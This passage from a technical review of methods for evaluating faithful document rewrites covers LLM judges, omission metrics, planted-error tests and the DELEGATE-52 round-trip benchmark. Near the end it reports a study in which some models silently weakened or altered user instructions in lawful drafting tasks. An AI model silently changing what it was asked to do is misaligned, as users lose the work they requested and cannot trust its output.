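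Only the faithful rewrite gets full marks on both. B's single mistake again counts twice, and only the error labels distinguish B from a rewrite that omits one claim and invents another.

Song and colleagues ran the method on GPT-4 and compared its scores with human judgments of news summaries. The figures below are Spearman correlations for individual summaries. G-Eval is an earlier LLM judge that gives a whole summary one score for each quality.

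| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| BERTScore | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| SummaC | 0.81 | not tested |
| G-Eval | 0.83 | 0.30 |
| FineSurE | 0.84 | 0.68 |

FineSurE has a small lead over the entailment methods on faithfulness, 0.84 against 0.81, though Song and colleagues call it significant. Its main advantage is in completeness, where a list of what to look for helps most. That comparison is somewhat unfair to G-Eval, because they used its coherence score as a stand-in for completeness, but they report that FineSurE also beat a version of G-Eval adapted to the task. The quality of the list also matters, since the correlation for completeness fell from 0.68 to 0.55 when GPT-4, rather than people, extracted the key facts.

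The judge was much better at detecting errors than at identifying their type. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct sentences and on faulty ones) was 86.4%, but it identified the error type correctly only 42.2% of the time. GPT-4o, a newer model from 2024, reached 91.8% and 52.6%. So a count of flagged sentences was more reliable that year than a breakdown into contradictions and additions.

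### Later methods for finding omissions

Checks for omission have received less attention than checks for hallucination, and two papers from 2025 try to address this. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) points out that when a judge is given two long texts in a single prompt and asked what is missing, it sometimes matches a passage of the reference to itself instead of to the text under test, and so reports that nothing is missing.

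The method splits each text into statements that make sense on their own, replacing words like "he" with names. For each reference statement, it looks for candidates in the other text, first by shared words and then by similar vectors. A language model, which never sees both texts whole, then judges whether a candidate, or a small group of candidates together, implies the reference statement. Recall is the share of reference statements judged to be implied.

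Allowing a group of candidates is important for restructured text, where one source sentence may become two points under different headings. The last step is just as important, because matching by vector similarity also produces false matches. Ardestani and colleagues give the example of "Nobel Prize in Literature" and "Nobel Peace Prize".

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, compared three ways of finding what an answer leaves out of its background texts. One splits everything into small statements and tests pairs of them for entailment. Another writes questions about the texts, answers them from the background and from the answer under test, and compares the results. The third simply asks a language model to list what is covered and what is missing. All three produce the same score:

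comprehensiveness = covered statements / (covered + missing statements)

Testing pairs takes 2rc + c(c − 1) comparisons for r statements in the answer and c in the background, so a source and a rewrite with 200 statements each would need 119,800. This method was also the least accurate of the three, probably because the model was given each statement without its context.

Asking a model directly did best on average. With the best of five models, its scores agreed with what was known about the answers 85% of the time, against 81% for the best version of the question method. But its results depended much more on the choice of model, and irrelevant material in longer texts could mislead it. The tests used answers to single questions, and they included a relevance filter that an evaluator of restructured documents would have to switch off.

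Scores from different methods aren't interchangeable. When Dejl and colleagues measured the completeness of the same answers, written by the open model gpt-oss-120b, the question method gave 0.71 and asking the judge directly gave 0.83. They suspect the questions covered more of the small facts. A completeness score of 0.83 therefore means little without the list of claims used to calculate it.

### LLM judges with a rubric

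An LLM judge takes the source, the rewrite and a rubric, and returns a score, usually with a reason. It can use the whole document, accept a rewrite that merges sentences, and follow instructions about severity, but it can also misapply the rubric. Jing, Billa and Godbout asked five language models to score travel-related texts for faithfulness from 1 to 5. The set included real outputs, which they assumed were correct, and copies in which GPT-4o had changed or added a fact.

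GPT-4 did best overall, yet it gave the lowest score to 6.8% of 1,393 correct sentences. Most of these were single sentences from longer summaries. GPT-4 criticized "No further assistance was requested" for not capturing the essence of the conversation, which is a problem of omission rather than faithfulness. Llama 3.1-8B, a much smaller model, marked down a property description for leaving out details of the kitchen. Claude 3 Haiku was too lenient, giving a 5 to the statement that several changes had been made to a reservation when, according to the source, there had been none.

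Those models are old, and current ones probably misread such a plain contradiction less often. The confusion between omission and hallucination depends more on how the judging step is designed. A judge that sees one headed point at a time will find it incomplete, so the prompt for that step should ask only whether the source supports the point. Jing and colleagues also found that every judge they tested struggled where a rubric rule against unsupported adjectives clashed with one of the tasks, which had allowed the writing model to choose expressive adjectives.

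An automatic judge may give the same text different scores on different runs. Song and colleagues ran G-Eval and FineSurE three times each and measured how well the runs agreed. For completeness, agreement was 0.80 for G-Eval and 0.85 for FineSurE. For conciseness, it was 0.76 and 0.91. Many small yes/no decisions, as in FineSurE, seem to give steadier results than one overall grade, as in G-Eval.

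In *Beyond LLM-as-a-Judge*, Alam, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) avoid this variation with OmniScore, a family of small models that always return the same score for the same input. This makes it easier to compare rewrites from different months. However, they trained the models on about 539,000 examples that GPT-4.1 had scored, so the models are likely to repeat its mistakes. OmniScore's definition of faithfulness also covers additions, omissions and distortions together, so a low score doesn't show which one occurred. People rated 8,617 texts for the project and agreed least about paraphrases, the task closest to restructuring.

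The judge is often weaker than the model it judges. For example, Diandaru and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to score rewrites by several systems, including GPT-6 Astra, for faithfulness and preserved structure. Checking a text is easier than writing it, so a weaker judge may still work, but confirming this requires comparing its scores with human ratings of the same rewrites. Alam and colleagues cite a finding that statistical corrections for a judge's bias do little to reduce the human labelling needed if the judge is no more accurate than the model under test.

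### Testing judges with planted errors

One way to test an automatic judge is to add more and more errors to a text and check whether its score falls. Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues took 100 questions people had typed into Google, with reference answers of 250 to 700 characters. For each answer, a language model wrote a faithful paraphrase, A0, and four versions with progressively more errors, A1 to A4. In an answer about American independence, A1 changes the date of the Declaration from July 4 to August 5, 1776. In A4, the year is 1781 and the colonies gain independence from Spain.

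Three methods were used to score the 500 answers against the references. In the first, six open models acted as judges. The second, a widely used package called RAGAS, split the texts into claims and used GPT-4o-mini to compare them. The third, a cheaper variant, used an open model to split the texts and a small entailment model to compare the claims. A perfect method's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the level of damage.

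| Method | Pearson correlation | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| Six LLM judges | −0.62 to −0.74 | −0.70 to −0.86 |
| RAGAS with GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Claims from Gemma 3 12B, entailment model | −0.82 | −0.96 |
| Claims from Llama 3.3 70B, entailment model | −0.83 | −0.94 |

The fairest comparison is between the two uses of Llama 3.3 70B. Tau was −0.86 when it served as a judge and −0.94 when it did the first step of a claim-by-claim check, so the method made a difference even with the same model.

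But the test suits methods that count claims. Each level damages more facts than the one before, so a score equal to the share of correct facts will follow the levels closely, while scores from a judge that weighs errors by importance might not. In the independence example, the question was whom the United States won its independence from, and the answer stays right until A4. A judge could reasonably pass the first three damaged versions if the rubric covered only whether the answer was correct. Counting claims is the right approach for a restructured document, where every detail matters.

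People also had trouble judging the damaged answers. Two evaluators blindly compared 80 of them with a human expert's versions and chose the one in each pair that better fitted the intended level of damage. They rarely preferred opposite versions, but their agreement beyond chance was low (kappa 0.11). The experiments first appeared in 2025 and used older automatic judges, so the correlations are out of date, but an evaluator can still copy the design by planting errors in rewrites that people have already found faithful.

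Gharsallah and colleagues acknowledge that they tested no harmless changes other than the paraphrase in A0. A test set for restructuring should include faithful texts in a new order, with merged sentences and added headings, because otherwise a judge that marks every change as unfaithful would score very well.

### When the judge and the label disagree

A judge that disagrees with a human label may be right. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash look for hallucinations in expert-labeled news summaries, 235 from QAGS-C and 1,600 from SummEval. Each model gave a reason and quoted the first unsupported passage it found. Both models agreed with the label on 83% of the QAGS-C summaries and 85% of the SummEval ones.

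Two adjudicators then reviewed all 41 conflicts in QAGS-C and the first 100 of 242 in SummEval. When both models' answers differed from the label, the adjudicators agreed with the models in 15 of 21 QAGS-C cases and 55 of 63 SummEval cases. With the new labels, Gemini's accuracy on QAGS-C rose from 87.7% to 96.2% and GPT-5 Mini's from 86.0% to 90.2%. The gains on SummEval were smaller, and they were partly estimated because nobody reviewed the other 142 conflicts.

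When both models reported a hallucination that the label had missed, the adjudicators agreed with them in 43 of 44 cases across the two datasets. When both models found nothing wrong in a summary labelled as hallucinated, the adjudicators agreed in only 27 of 40. Readers can easily check a reported error against the quoted passage, but they have nothing to check when the answer is "none". These results support using judges to flag possible errors, but they are also a reason for caution about texts the judges pass.

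Several features of the study favoured the models. The adjudicators were two of the authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. If they still disagreed after discussion, the label was decided by a vote among five labels, two of which came from the models. Nobody rechecked the summaries on which the original label and both models had agreed, so any mistake they shared still counts as correct. Atasoy and colleagues show convincingly that the old labels contain errors, but 96% is probably too high. A stricter version would show the adjudicator the source and the disputed passage, but not who had flagged it or why.

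Low agreement between a judge and a set of human labels can therefore have at least two causes. Similarly, models and people showed low overlap on error spans partly because the people disagreed with each other. Reading 50 of the cases where the judge and the labels disagree will usually show which cause is more common.

### Round trips and DELEGATE-52

The round trips of Laban and colleagues test models without labels or a judge of the edited text. Their test suite, DELEGATE-52, pairs each edit with an instruction that undoes it. If M is the model and s the original document, one round trip is:

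t = M(s, edit)

s′ = M(t, inverse edit)

score = similarity of s and s′, from 0 to 1

The second step runs in a new session, so the model has no access to the original. A perfect model would return the same document, or one with the same content.

The suite has 310 working environments in 52 fields, including recipes, subtitles, crystallography and music notation. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and some related files that the model doesn't need. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions.

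The similarity score is different for every field. A program first parses the document into labelled parts, which for a recipe are the ingredients with their quantities, the steps and the tips. It then compares the parts, with ingredients counting for 40% of the score, steps for 40% and tips for 20%. Writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g or reordering the ingredients doesn't lower the score, but a wrong quantity lowers it sharply. ROUGE-L tends to penalize those harmless changes more than a wrong quantity.

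These are the average scores, out of 100, for six of the 19 models:

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

By the end, the average loss across all 19 models was about half, twice that of the best three. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were level after one round trip but 16 points apart after ten, so a short test can miss a large difference.

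Most of the damage came from sudden failures rather than slow wear. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip critical, and such drops account for about 80% of the total loss. By the end, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs and 50% of Claude 4.6 Opus's had had at least one. The other runs had none, so an average score of 73 doesn't mean that a typical document lost 27% of its content.

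Results also varied by field and document length. On Python code, 17 of the 19 models scored at least 98 after 20 interactions, meaning they returned the document almost unchanged. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored that high in only 11 of the 52 fields. GPT 5.4 finished at 91 on 1,000-token documents and at 60 on 10,000-token documents. Removing the unneeded files raised its score on the main test from 71.5 to 77.8. Giving it basic tools for editing files and running code lowered the score to 68.3.

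### General-purpose measures against the parsers

Writing 52 parsers takes a lot of work, so Laban and colleagues checked whether general-purpose measures would have done as well. They sampled 9,851 returned documents evenly across fields and scores, and compared how each measure ranked them with how the parsers did. They repeated this for the roughly 4,600 documents whose length was within 20% of the original's, because a document that has lost half its text is easy to catch.

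| Measure | Correlation, all documents | Correlation, similar length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 as judge | 0.63 | 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.62 | about 0.40 |
| BERTScore | 0.41 | 0.28 |

Over all the documents, ROUGE-L did almost as well as a frontier model of the time used as a judge. On the harder half, the judge was better but still weak. According to the paper's main text, it explained at most 25% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation (0.47² = 0.22), but this applies only to documents of similar length. Over the whole sample, the judge explained 40% (0.63² = 0.40).

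ROUGE-L tended to penalize harmless changes, while the judge tended to give high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious errors. The judge's mistake is more dangerous for restructured documents, which usually keep most of their length.

This is strong evidence against asking a judge for one overall grade. The researchers asked GPT 5.4 to rate equivalence from 0 to 100, but having it check claims one by one might have worked better. They also compared its ratings with the results of a set of parsing programs, whose weights they chose, rather than with human judgments, so some of the disagreement may come from parser errors.

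The judge costs $4 to $5 per 1,000 judgments, which Laban and colleagues call too expensive for large-scale use. Their experiment needed many judgments, but most evaluators would find that price cheap. The StruXGPT annotators cost 2,000 yuan, or about $280, for 1,000 rewrites.

### What a round trip can miss

The method works only for edits that can be exactly reversed. It doesn't work for summaries or rewrites in plainer words, because nobody can specify how to recover the original wording. Even reordering sections can be reversed only if the model keeps a record of the original order, as many of the edits require.

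A high score also doesn't mean the edit was good. A model that returned the document unchanged both times would score 100. To check for this, Laban and colleagues had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 single steps. Models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of the steps, but did only part of it in 16.7%, which probably makes the reverse step easier and the score too high. The score also can't be used to tell whether an error arose in the first step or the second. If a model adds a sentence in the first step and removes it in the second, the addition doesn't affect the score.

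The parser is the hardest part to replace for ordinary prose. It can count the ingredients in a recipe, but extracting the claims from an essay takes a person or a language model. A round trip on a restructured report would therefore need a claim-by-claim comparison at the end. The round trip could still help in choosing between models before anyone reads a rewrite.

Nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for the models of late 2026. They may well be much higher, since OpenAI's models rose from 14.7 to 71.5 in the 16 months between the tested versions of GPT-4o and GPT 5.4. But better models can still change content without warning. *I Know Better Than You* (AlShikh, 2026) gave 15 models 145 lawful business writing tasks, such as drafting payment terms that the parties had already negotiated. Claude Opus 5.5 silently weakened or altered the instructions in 42.8% of tasks and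 Claude Fable 5.2 in 29.7%, compared with an average of 5.8% for the other 13 models. These were drafting tasks, so the figures don't predict how often the same models would alter a source. However, a judge tends to pass fluent and sensible changes of this kind.

### Dividing the work

Ordinary code should do the exact checks. It can list the numbers, dates, names and negations in both texts and report any that appear in only one. It should convert units first, so that 0.2 kg matches 200 g. Dejl, Barry and colleagues gave some of their language models a separate tool for comparing quantities because the models did this poorly on their own. Where possible, the code should also check that each number still refers to the same thing, since swapping two doses leaves the list of numbers unchanged.

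On the clinic rewrites, such a check would flag the missing "not" in B, the missing "two" in C, and the change from "not approved" to "excluded" in A. It would pass the advice in D. Exact checks are therefore useful for finding possible errors but unreliable for judging whether a rewrite is faithful.

After the code has run, an automatic judge should check the rewrite's claims against the original and the original's claims against the rewrite. It should quote the passage behind each decision and review everything the code flagged. It would clear A and should find the advice in D. Contradictions, omissions and additions should stay in separate columns, as they do for human raters.

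People have to measure how often the judge is wrong by checking a set of rewrites themselves. Suppose 200 of 10,000 rewrites contain a serious error, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of the good ones. It flags 180 bad rewrites and 490 good ones, so people have 670 to read instead of 10,000, and about one in four of those is bad. The other 9,330 include 20 bad rewrites that the judge missed. A random sample of 300 from that group would contain none of the 20 about half the time, so finding no errors in the sample doesn't show that the judge caught them all.

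Human reviewers should therefore start with errors that could change a reader's decision and cases where the code and the judge disagree. They should check a larger sample of passed rewrites for documents such as dosing instructions, where even 20 missed errors would be too many. The evaluator also has to compare the judge with people again whenever the judge, its prompt or the writing model changes, because the 90% and 5% figures apply only to the combination that people checked.
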